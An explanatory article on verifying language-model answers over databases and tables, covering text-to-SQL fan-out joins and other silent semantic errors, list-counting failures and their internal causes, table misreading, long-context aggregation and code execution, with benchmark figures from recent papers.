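# Checking Language-Model Answers over Structured Data: Recomputation, Retries, Model Agreement and Verifier Models

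## What it means to check an answer computed from data

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning an ordinary question, such as "What were our sales in March?", into a query that a database can run. Large language models now do most of this work, and companies give them to staff who have never written a query. A model can also read a small table in its prompt and reply with the figure directly. Either way, the person who asked gets a number with little basis for judging whether it is correct.

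Language models get the number wrong fairly often. *FlinkEval* (2026) tests them on queries for Flink, a system for querying data that keeps arriving. It covers several recent models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google. Between 65% and 80% of their queries passed. All of them did 7 to 11 points worse on live streams than on a fixed snapshot of the data, so everyday questions are probably somewhat easier than the overall score suggests. Even so, about one wrong answer in five is a lot for a sales report.

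Checking an answer means trying to find out whether it is right before anyone acts on it. In normal use nobody has an answer key, so every check has to compare the answer with something else.

### Tables, queries and joins

A database keeps its data in tables. The definition in PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used database program, is "a named collection of rows", where every row has the same named columns. A small shop might have a table called orders, with one row per order:

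| order_id | customer | month | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | March | 100 |
| 2 | Ben | March | 50 |
| 3 | Ana | March | 30 |
| 4 | Cal | March | 70 |
| 5 | Ben | April | 40 |

SQL is the standard language for querying such tables. The query for March sales is short:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March';
```

The WHERE part keeps the four March rows, SUM adds their amounts, and the database returns 250.

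Computing one figure from many records like this is called aggregation. Crunchy Data's *Aggregate Functions*, a hosted copy of another PostgreSQL manual page, gives the usual examples: count, sum, average, maximum and minimum. The same four rows yield 4 orders, an average order of 62.5 and a largest order of 100. Ana ordered twice, so the shop had 3 customers in March, and the query has to count different names (`COUNT(DISTINCT customer)`) instead of rows.

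Most databases spread their data over several tables. The shop has a second one, items, with a row for every item in every order: two rows for order 1, one each for orders 2 and 3, three for order 4 and one for order 5. To find out how many items Ana bought in March, a query needs the customer's name from one table and the items from the other. This is the job of a join, which, in the description in PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables*, combines rows from one table with rows from a second according to a rule for pairing them. Here the rule is that the order numbers match. For March the result has seven rows:

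| order_id | customer | amount | item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100 | first |
| 1 | Ana | 100 | second |
| 2 | Ben | 50 | first |
| 3 | Ana | 30 | first |
| 4 | Cal | 70 | first |
| 4 | Cal | 70 | second |
| 4 | Cal | 70 | third |

The joined table correctly shows that Ana bought three items, but it can't be used to add up sales. Ana's 100 now appears twice and Cal's 70 three times, so SUM(amount) gives 490, and counting the rows gives 7 orders.

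Database people call this fan-out, and it long predates language models. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* describes almost the same case, in which three orders worth 124.84 appear to total 223.44 after a join to their items, and warns that someone could make the mistake "without even realizing". *A Decade of Systems for Human Data Interaction* (2025) gives an advertising example in which analysts join a table of users to a table of the adverts those users saw. Each user's figures then appear once per advert, which inflates the totals.

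### Queries that fail and queries that mislead

Suppose the model had written `SUM(price)` in the sales query. The orders table has no `price` column, so the database would return an error instead of a figure. Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, sort such failures into queries that exceed a time limit, queries that name tables or columns that do not exist, and a remaining group of syntax errors and mismatched data types. Ordinary software can detect any of these failures without information about what the data mean.

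The joined query is valid SQL and produces no error message. Its result, 490, is the correct sum of the seven amounts, but it is not the total for March sales. This is a semantic error, which leaves the query or answer well formed but makes it answer a different question from the one the person asked. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea formally. If O(q, D) is the output of query q on database D, and O(Q, D) is the output that would correctly answer the question Q, then a semantic error e is one whose presence in the query makes O(q, D) ≠ O(Q, D).

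In practice, nobody has the right-hand side of this definition. *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes syntax errors from semantic errors by where the evidence for them comes from. The database's error message is enough to establish a syntax error, while a semantic error takes a known correct answer or a person who can judge the result. The paper gives the example of a query that ends in LIMIT 1, an instruction to return a single row, when the user wanted ties included. The query returns one row, and nothing in the result shows that other rows tied with it.

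*BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 1,500 database questions in several phrasings and recorded both error messages and accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote SQL that raised an error 0.3% of the time, but only 76.5% of its queries were right, so nearly 99% of its wrong answers came from queries that ran without an error. That share was 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (1.9% errors, 72.1% right) and about 57% for the much smaller Gemma-4-26B (16.4% errors, 62.3% right). These models are no longer the newest, but the pattern across them suggests that greater capability mostly removes the mistakes that are easy to notice.

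In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) show the same shift within a single model. They gave 500 questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, first without telling it which tables and columns the database had. Of its queries, 488 failed, 11 were right, and one ran but returned the wrong result. When they supplied the names and added a validator for column references, failures fell to 13 and right answers rose to 313, but the number of queries that ran and returned a wrong result rose to 174. With these changes, 97% of queries ran without failing but only 63% were right, so anyone monitoring only the error log would have overestimated the system's reliability.

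Even when the query is correct, the answer can still be wrong, because many systems have the model put the result into a sentence. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, built an agent over Chicago crime records and scored separately whether its SQL ran, whether the result was right and whether the summary matched the result. They describe a case in which the model miscopied numbers from the result into the summary. In the shop, for example, the query might return 250 and the model might write 520 in its reply.

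### Why 490 looks right

Someone who can see the orders table will spot the problem with 490 in a few seconds, but the person who asked usually sees only the reply. They can't rule out 490 from the reply alone, because a shop whose orders run from 30 to 100 could easily take that much in a month. The join also distorts some figures more than others.

| Question about March | From the orders table | From the joined table |
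|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 250 | 490 |
| Number of orders, counting rows | 4 | 7 |
| Average order | 62.5 | 70 |
| Largest order | 100 | 100 |
| Number of different customers | 3 | 3 |

The average is off by 12%, which few people would notice. The largest order and the number of different customers are correct, because repeating a row changes neither. So a careful user who tests the system by asking for the largest order, remembering that it was 100, would trust the total too.

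The answer "4 customers" needs no join at all. A query with `COUNT(customer)` counts the rows that have a customer's name in them, and March has four. Four orders from four customers is what most people would guess anyway. To object, you would have to know that Ana came back. (A model that reads the table directly and miscounts the names would give an equally believable reply.)

Inflated figures are harder to notice in larger databases. Holistics' *Fan out resolution*, a manual page from a company that sells analytics software, notes that at real data volumes they "still look plausible". An answer of zero can be easier to notice as wrong. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the question is how many women opened accounts at one bank branch, and the model's query returns 0 because it writes the branch name and the code for "female" differently from the database. Correcting both values would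 still leave a faulty join, and the query would then return 23 instead of the correct 26. That result is arguably more dangerous than the zero because people are less likely to question it.

### Where the right answer comes from

To measure any of this, researchers need to know which answers are right, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with already recorded answers, called reference answers. For a database question, the reference answer is normally a query written by a person and its result. Researchers score the model by running its query on the same data and comparing the results, allowing for trivial differences. Rao and colleagues, for example, ignored row order and letter case and rounded numbers to two decimals.

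Comparing results is the sensible way to check a query, but a faulty query can still return the right result. If the faulty join is run on April instead of March, it correctly returns 40, because Ben's order has only one item and nothing repeats. Rao and colleagues point out more generally that a query can match on one snapshot of a database for reasons that would not hold on other data.

Reference answers can also be wrong or too narrow. *DRL* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 50 queries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, sampled at random from 382 that ran but did not match the reference. Ten of the 50 mismatches were not failures of the model's reasoning. One occurred only because the reference rounded its figure, though the question did not mention rounding. Another occurred because "trading volume" could mean money or number of shares. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimates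 from a human audit that 17.5% of 508 questions had a suspect reference query, meaning one that expressed the question less accurately than the model's query did.

Questions also leave details unspecified, and the reference answer assumes one choice for each. Hill and colleagues rewrote every question in two styles, one in everyday business terms and one that named the tables and columns and spelled out details such as how to treat ties. They kept the same reference answers for both. Averaged over the nine models, 88.9% of SQL queries were right for the explicit wording and 56.1% for the business wording. Some of that gap comes from models misunderstanding the question, but some must come from questions that don't say which of several reasonable figures is wanted, and checking the arithmetic can't reveal which one was meant.

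In the rest of the argument, "right" means "matches the reference answer". A check is therefore marked down when it correctly objects to a wrong reference answer.

### Scoring a check

A check can pass a wrong answer or flag a right one, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Many systems also have the model revise its answer, which takes two more numbers to measure. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

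Take 100 invented answers, 30 wrong and 70 right. A check goes over all of them and, as a separate experiment, a model revises all of them:

| Answer at the start | Number | The check flags | The revision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 18 (recall 60%) | 9 to right (fix rate 30%) |
| Right | 70 | 7 (false-alarm rate 10%) | 7 to wrong (break rate 10%) |

The revision repairs 9 answers and spoils 7, so the total rises from 70 right to 72. In general, if a share w of the answers is wrong at the start, revision changes accuracy by

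fix rate × w − break rate × (1 − w).

A better model has a smaller w, so revision has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. With 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones, the same two rates would repair 3 and spoil 9, leaving 6 more wrong answers than before. You can therefore learn very little about whether revision helps from the fix rate or the number of repaired answers alone.

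Gong and colleagues report figures that illustrate both pairs of rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on a standard benchmark. When the model reviewed its own queries with no outside information, it repaired 22 and spoiled 21. The reported percentages imply about 1,440 queries, of which about 850 were right at the start, so the fix rate was just under 4% and the break rate about 2.5%. When the model only judged whether each query was right, its recall was 10%, and the false-alarm rate works out at roughly 5%. Its verdict was correct on 60.5% of queries, while a check that never flagged anything would have scored 59%.

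### What each kind of check compares the answer with

Recomputation checks the answer against the data. Ordinary code adds up the March orders again or tests a constraint, such as that March sales cannot exceed 290, the total of all five orders. An answer of 490 fails that test. This is a deterministic check, meaning that it gives the same verdict every time. Retrying returns the answer to the model that produced it, along with an error message if there is one. Without an error message, the model can only reread its own work. Both versions count as self-correction. Self-consistency takes several answers from the same model and keeps the most common, while cross-model agreement compares the answer with those that other models reached separately. A verifier model judges the finished answer against the question without having to solve the problem again. Working systems tend to combine several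 of these methods. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model inspects each query for fan-out before it runs, the query passes through a chain of deterministic checks, and a model afterwards reviews the question, the query and the first few rows of the result. That last reviewer can reject hundreds of rows returned for "how many tickets?". A question about March sales calls for a single number, and 490 is one, so the reviewer could detect that error only from the join in the query.

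## How models miscount lists and misread tables

When a model reads the shop's orders in its prompt and gives the March total directly, it leaves no query to inspect. The model has to find the right rows, copy their values and combine them itself, and it can go wrong at each step. Counting is the simplest case to study because its only arithmetic is adding one.

### Counting a short list

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models a list in brackets, asked how many items it contained and told them to return only an integer. For each length from 3 to 15 items, the researchers made 20 lists of each of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one foreign language, words from several foreign languages, and random strings of consonants and digits. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts (13 lengths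 × 20 lists × 5 kinds).

All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them. Qwen comes from Alibaba, Gemma from Google, Llama from Meta and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. R1-Distill is a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained to reason in writing before it answers.

| Model | Right | Even minus odd | Share of wrong answers that were too low | Commonest wrong answers |
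|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | +10 | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | +40 | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | +36 | 75% | 12, 13, 8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | +39 | 92% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | −24 | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | +24 | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | +5 | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |

"Even minus odd" is the accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus the accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, in percentage points, across all five kinds of list. The other columns cover common words only.

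Models that merely lost track of long lists would all make similar mistakes, and these models don't. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only one in twenty of the lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. When Llama was wrong, its answer was almost always too low. OLMo's wrong answers were usually too low as well, but they piled up on a few middling numbers. A smaller Gemma model, which the researchers tested separately, fell back on a single middling number for longer lists and so got some odd lengths right by accident. (Different wrong numbers would help anyone who compares models, though 12 is among the three commonest wrong answers for five of the seven.)

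The gap between even and odd lengths remained in the retested Qwen and Gemma models when the researchers reworded the question. It also remained in a more practical version, in which the model had to state how many arguments it would pass to a piece of software. A model that rounds an odd count up to the next even number is off by one, and hardly anyone would question a report of 12 customers when there were 11.

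### Tokens and attention

One common explanation for miscounting is tokenization. Language models receive text as tokens, whole words or fragments of words, and a model that receives fragments may lose track of where one item ends and the next begins. If so, lists that break into more fragments should be harder to count. In tests by Ait Hou and colleagues, random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet all seven models counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 points. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped, so the result rules out only the simple version of the explanation, that more fragments always make counting harder.

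In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Three gave a wrong count, even though each word was a single token rather than several fragments.

Another explanation is that miscounts come from attention, the mechanism by which a network combines information from different positions in the text. Attention computes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so each item's share shrinks as the list grows. This would make accuracy decline steadily with length, which doesn't fit well with a model that is right at 10, wrong at 11 and right again at 12. Venkatesh also measured how widely each model spread its attention over the list. The two models that counted correctly spread it about as evenly as the three that did not.

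A more basic reason to expect trouble from attention is that it takes averages, and an average does not record how many items went into it. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*. The average of 0 and 2 is 1, and the average of a single 1 is also 1. Add a 0 to each list and the averages become 2/3 and 1/2, so the old average and the new item are not enough to work out the new average. Duplicates are also a problem, because a second order from Ana changes the average but should not change the number of different customers. Song and colleagues note that this limit applies to one averaging step and not to a whole network, which has other components and can perform many steps. Researchers can measure whether networks get around it in practice.

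### The count inside the network

A network represents each position in the text as a set of numbers, often several thousand, which every layer updates. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to those numbers to see what can be predicted from them. Ait Hou and colleagues recorded the numbers at the point where the model's answer begins, for 520 lists of common words. Their probe computes *w · h + b*, where *h* is the recorded numbers, *w* is the weight given to each one and *b* is a constant, and rounds the result. The researchers chose the weights to match the true length on four fifths of the lists and tested the formula on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every list.

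When a model answered wrongly, the probe still gave the true length in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes fitted to shuffled lengths were right about 7% of the time, roughly chance for 13 possible lengths. Information about the true length is therefore usually present just before the model writes a wrong one, which is strong evidence against any explanation in which the network never forms a count.

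A probe shows that the researchers' formula can extract the count from the model's internal numbers, but the model's own output layer may not do so. The probe therefore can't establish that the model knows the answer and fails to say it. The internal count is also limited. A probe fitted only to lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list and got none of them right, so the count is not a tally that simply keeps rising. When the model's answer was wrong, probes fitted to the number it actually wrote predicted that number in 40% to 76% of cases. For Llama the figure was 76%, compared with 96% for the true count, so its internal numbers carried both the right answer and, to a large extent, the wrong one.

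Probes are not much use for checking business answers because they need access to the network's internal numbers, which companies that sell models as an online service generally don't provide.

### From a count to a printed number

If the model has the correct count internally, the error must arise between that count and the printed answer. Two papers from May 2026 investigate the cause.

Venkatesh tracked which number each network would print if it stopped after a given layer. For a list of ten apples, the smallest Llama model's leading candidate was 12 before layer 14 of 16 and 8 after it, and the model printed 8. The change happened in the layer's MLP, a component that processes each position separately. That MLP also changed 12 to 8 for lists of 8, 9, 12 and 15 words, so it was not responding to the list's length. In the other two models that failed, an MLP between 85% and 93% of the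 way through the network also made the final switch to a wrong number.

Disabling the component changed the error without correcting it. The smallest Llama still answered 8 for ten words and now answered 16 for twelve. In the next larger Llama, which normally answered 14, replacing the component's output with its average from other prompts brought the answers closer, to 11 for ten words and 13 for twelve. Putting commas between the words corrected that model's count, but not the smaller one's.

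*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) examines the last step, in which the network chooses the next token. The network scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final internal numbers *h* by that token's row of weights, so the score for "7" is *w₇ · h*. Suppose *h* moves along some direction *d* as the count rises. If *w₇* is at right angles to *d*, then *w₇ · d* = 0 and a change in the count does not affect the score for "7". Garcia measured the angle in models from the Qwen3, Mistral and Pythia families and found cosines of at most 0.032, where 0 means exactly at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of two of these networks, typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the output weights for digits are about as unaligned with the count as one would expect if training had never aligned them.

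Garcia's attempts at repair are more informative than the angle:

| Qwen3-8B, counting named things in a passage | Choosing among nine digits | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Only the nine digit rows retrained (36,864 weights) | 60.7% | 0% |
| Small additions to the attention layers (7.67 million weights) | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Retraining the digit rows helped a great deal when the model could choose only a digit, and not at all when it could write anything. If misaligned output weights were the whole problem, the middle row should have done better. The success of the attention repair suggests that in this model the count often fails to travel from the words being counted to the place where the answer begins. Garcia's main probe took its readings at those words, so its near-perfect accuracy is compatible with this. (The unchanged model's accuracy also varied between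 0.1% and 38.8% with the form of the prompt and the way of extracting the answer, so small differences between such experiments mean little.)

Ait Hou and colleagues tested directly whether one repair works for several models. They reversed and halved the output of a late MLP, which corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. Even in Qwen, the change made 182 right answers wrong while correcting only 84 wrong ones. All three papers report that a simple formula can extract the count, but they differ on where the model loses it, which may well vary from model to model.

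A remedy that takes much less work is to have the model write out the items before it gives the number. On lists of 10 to 15 items, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B to between 98% and 100%. OLMo 2 32B reached 100% on lists of even length and 97% on lists of odd length. But the method works only if the written list is complete, and models copying from a table sometimes leave rows out.

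### Misread and skipped cells

If a model adds up the March orders step by step but skips order 3, it gets 100 + 50 + 70 = 220 instead of 250. If it includes order 3 but takes Cal's amount from the row below, where Ben's April order is worth 40, it gets 100 + 50 + 30 + 40 = 220 as well. In both cases the model adds correctly but uses the wrong set of values.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, call these data referencing errors. An incorrect citation gives a value, row or column that does not match the table, and omitted information means that the response leaves out part of the table that the question requires. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, look for both kinds in the full written reasoning of nine models. These are the results on WikiTableQuestions, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia tables:

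| Model | Answers right | Responses with a referencing error | Wrong answers whose reasoning had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 14% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43% | 18% | 24% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76% | 19% | 52% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% | 36% | 56% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 46% | 67% |
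| Llama 4 Scout | 56% | 46% | 73% |

Most of these models are small, and within the Qwen3 family the larger models have lower rates. The judge was right about 93% of the time on a sample that people checked, so the low rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, is less certain than the high rates.

A model can become more accurate on table questions without making fewer referencing errors. Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after further training on table questions. The training raised its accuracy from 43% to 76%, but the share of responses with a referencing error rose slightly, from 18% to 19%. Responses with these errors can still reach the right answer, as 47% of them did for Qwen3-8B. For example, a model that skipped order 3 would still find the shop's largest order. Someone who checks only final answers would miss these errors, and the same kind of error could make the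 answer to the next question wrong.

Telling the model to be careful barely helps. Yang and colleagues added an instruction to use only the table, not to omit, miscite or invent anything, and to make every cited value match exactly. Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 14.0% to 12.5%, and its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 77.5%. Models that reread their own reasoning often repeated their first misreading, relying on what they had already written instead of the table.

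The causes of errors in copying values from tables are less clear than the causes of miscounting. In preliminary experiments, researchers increased a model's attention to the table just before it cited a value, and it made fewer errors. Weak attention may therefore matter more for copying values than it seems to for counting items.

### A critic that checks only the references

If skipped and miscopied values cause wrong answers, catching them should raise accuracy. To test this, Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a critic that looked only for referencing errors. They split each response at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start rechecking their work, and had the model rewrite any segment the critic rejected, up to eight times. The largest gain was 11.96 points, for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, another table benchmark (from 54.8% to 66.7%). Qwen3-8B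 gained 1.8 points on WikiTableQuestions (from 77.1% to 78.9%).

These figures have a serious limitation: the researchers also gave the critic the correct answer. Without it, the critic sometimes accepted the response's version of the table and overlooked errors. The researchers told the critic to judge only the references, and they present the results as an estimate of the best such a critic could do. But a critic that has the correct answer is probably more likely to reject a passage that leads to a different one, so part of the gain may come from seeing the answer.

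For a more realistic test, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to do the same job without the reference answer. It improved results for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but by less than the first critic in eight of them. Distill-Qwen-7B gained 6.9 points on TableBench, and Qwen3-8B gained 1.1 on WikiTableQuestions. The second figure is the better guide for anyone already using a fairly capable model. The critic also reduced Qwen3-8B's referencing errors from 14.0% to 10.1% of responses, so most of them remained.

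### Longer inputs

The exports and reports that people give to models are much longer than a list of 15 words. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for aggregating information over long texts. Its synthetic half consists of short items such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. A model may have to work out how many messages are spam, or which topic became more common after a certain date, so it has to classify nearly every item and then combine the results.

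| Score on Oolong's synthetic half | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.3 | 64.3 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

The longest of these inputs is about the length of a book. For numerical answers, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count off by one scores 0.75 and a count off by four scores 0.32. The scores therefore overstate how often a count was exactly right.

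Misclassified items explain little of the decline. Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct category beside every item, so the models only had to find and count the relevant ones. The four models they tested improved by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the improvement did not consistently grow with length.

Some of the lost points come from missing answers rather than wrong ones. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions because its reasoning ran past the permitted length. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, describing the task as impossible. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 would give about 37 right answers and 46 wrong ones, and GPT-5.2 about 17 right and 15 wrong. GPT-5 scores higher on the benchmark, but a company worried about wrong figures in its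 reports might reasonably prefer GPT-5.2.

Length could make every question harder, including looking up a single fact. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) separates questions about one document ("What is the monthly rent?") from questions that need many ("How many leases does this landlord have?"). Roig, who works at the software company Kamiwaza AI, built the paper's benchmark, RIKER, by generating leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from a database, so every answer was known in advance.

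| Model | Question type | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | One document | 91.4% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Aggregation | 92.6% | 80.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | One document | 85.2% | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Aggregation | 95.5% | 75.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | One document | 90.2% | 89.4% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Aggregation | 85.5% | 61.3% | 52.4% |

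At the shortest length, the two Qwen models did better on aggregation than on single facts, so aggregation is not always the harder task. Aggregation gets much harder as the text grows, while looking up a fact gets only a little harder. Part of the reason must be that the collections hold more documents as they get longer (110, 369 and 637), so there are more records to miss. A model may therefore correctly quote the rent from any lease you name but miscount the leases.

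Roig tested only open-weight models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the newest proprietary models in the Oolong table, date from late 2025, and later models may well decline less steeply.

### What running code changes

Counting the shop's March customers takes one line of Python, a common programming language:

```python
len({o["customer"] for o in orders if o["month"] == "March"})
```

The curly brackets build a set, which keeps each name once, so the result is 3 no matter how many times Ana ordered. The program goes through every row exactly once and would work just as well on a million orders.

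Song and colleagues compared reading with running code on two open models from 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B. They turned Oolong's records into decisions that depend on an aggregate, such as whether to act immediately because more than 100 different users had reported an error. When the models read the records themselves, the best prompting method scored 57.4% for Qwen and 79.8% for Gemma on the 94 tasks that fitted within the models' input limit. Each task had two options, so Qwen barely beat the 50% expected from guessing. Both models scored 100% when they wrote a program and the researchers ran it. The 100% scores come from a different, larger set of 1,200 tasks, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is clearly large. The program method used an average of about 1,260 tokens per task for Qwen and 209 for Gemma.

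These tasks suited code unusually well, because the dataset already supplied a user number and a category for every record. Bertsch and colleagues built half of Oolong from transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many spells the players cast. The transcripts don't mark spells in a form that a program can count. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a keyword search and the ability to run code, it scored lower than when it read the whole text, by 16 points on one transcript and 18 points on two. Code adds up only what the search finds, and the search probably missed some relevant lines.

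Awkward layouts cause a similar problem. *ASTRA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with tables that have merged cells and several levels of headings. A model first reorganises the table as a tree, and the system then answers each question both by following the branches in words and by running a program over the tree. On SSTQA, a benchmark with many questions that depend on the meaning of headings, the answers in words were right 79.8% of the time and the programs' answers 75.3% of the time.

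A model can also choose wrongly when it is given the correct figure. Song and colleagues ran 3,969 of their two-option tasks with the exact aggregate in the prompt, so the model only had to apply the stated rule. Gemma chose correctly 100.0% of the time, but Qwen did so only 93.0% of the time. Qwen's perfect score with code suggests that it is safer to let the program make the comparison too.

Running code doesn't prevent semantic errors either. If the line above used square brackets instead of curly ones, it would build a list that keeps both of Ana's orders, and it would return 4 every time.

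## Queries that run but return the wrong figure

A program reliably goes through every row, but the model still has to specify which rows to use and what to compute from them. If it gets either wrong, the database runs the query exactly as written and returns the same wrong figure every time. The shop's two tables can show most of these errors.

### Joins that repeat or lose rows

Suppose someone asks for March sales and the number of items sold. The amounts are in one table and the items in the other, so this question does need both. A model might write:

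```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount), COUNT(*)
FROM orders o
JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.month = 'March';
```

The result is 490 and 7. Seven items is correct, because the joined table has one row per item, and 490 is wrong for exactly the same reason. To get both figures right, the query has to count each order's items before the join, so that every order still has one row:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount), SUM(i.n)
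FROM orders o
JOIN (SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS n
      FROM items GROUP BY order_id) i
  ON i.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.month = 'March';
```

This returns 250 and 7. Python has the same trap. In pandas, its usual library for tables, `march.merge(items, on="order_id")["amount"].sum()` also gives 490.

Keeping the faulty join but writing `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` fixes the total only when no two orders have the same amount, because the query adds each different amount once. It returns the correct 250 here because the four March orders all have different amounts. If Ben had also spent 100, the true total would be 300 and this query would return 200. People write such queries too. *SERL-SQL* (2026) reprints a benchmark question about forum posts whose reference query sums the distinct numbers of favourites, so two posts with the same number would count as one.

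Joins can also lose rows, because an ordinary join keeps only rows that have a match in the other table. Both queries above would omit an order with no entry in items, along with its amount. In an example from *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025), a model joins a table of schools to a table of test scores and drops every school without scores. Inconsistent names have the same effect. *SEMA-SQL* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer table lists "International Business Machines" and a sales table lists "IBM". None of the names in the example match exactly, so an ordinary join returns nothing. In a real database some of the names would match, and the query would return a believable total that covers only some of the customers.

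### Wrong counts, filters and columns

Other mistakes need only one table:

| Question about March | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| How many customers? | `COUNT(customer)` gives 4 | `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` gives 3 |
| How many orders over 50? | `amount >= 50` gives 3 | `amount > 50` gives 2 |
| What were total sales? | `month = 'march'` gives a blank | `month = 'March'` gives 250 |
| How many orders were above average? | `amount > 60` gives 2 | `amount > (SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March')` gives 2 |

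The mistake about above-average orders is the hardest to catch, because both versions give the right number on the current data. The average is 62.5, and a fixed threshold of 60 picks out the same orders. *FALCON* (2026) describes a model that made the same kind of mistake, turning "rated higher than average" into a rating above 4. Such a query can become wrong when the data change, even if nobody edits it.

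A filter that matches most of the right rows is worse than one that matches nothing, which at least produces a blank or a zero. If somebody had entered Cal's order under "Mar", the query for March would return 180, with no sign that 70 was missing.

Missing values cause similar trouble. SQL marks an unknown value as NULL, and SUM, AVG and COUNT of a column all skip it. If Cal's amount were NULL, the total would be 180 and the average 60, because the database would divide by three orders. `COUNT(*)` would still count four orders, so dividing the total by that count would give 45. Both calculations follow SQL's rules, and the choice between them depends on how the average should treat an order with an unknown amount.

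A query can also use the wrong column when two look alike. Suppose the orders table had both the month of the order and the month of payment, and Cal paid in April. A query on the payment month would return 180 for March, which is the figure for orders paid in March rather than orders placed in March. Estévez and colleagues list confusion between similarly named columns among the semantic errors in their astronomy system. Picking columns may not be the hardest part, though, because when they used Claude Opus 4.6 on queries of medium difficulty, it got the rows wrong much more often than the columns. A single filter can also have both the wrong column and the wrong value, as in a query in *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* that searched for the city "Fres" instead of the county "Fresno".

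To see how common each kind is, *AskWise* (2026) examined 100 queries that ran but matched neither of two reference queries. Half came from OpenAI's GPT Sol and half from Doubao Lite, a ByteDance model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex classified the differences, and a query could have several:

| Difference from the closer reference | Doubao Lite | GPT Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Output columns | 17 | 29 |
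| Source table or join | 15 | 13 |
| Aggregation | 13 | 14 |
| Filter | 11 | 8 |
| Ranking or ties | 5 | 9 |

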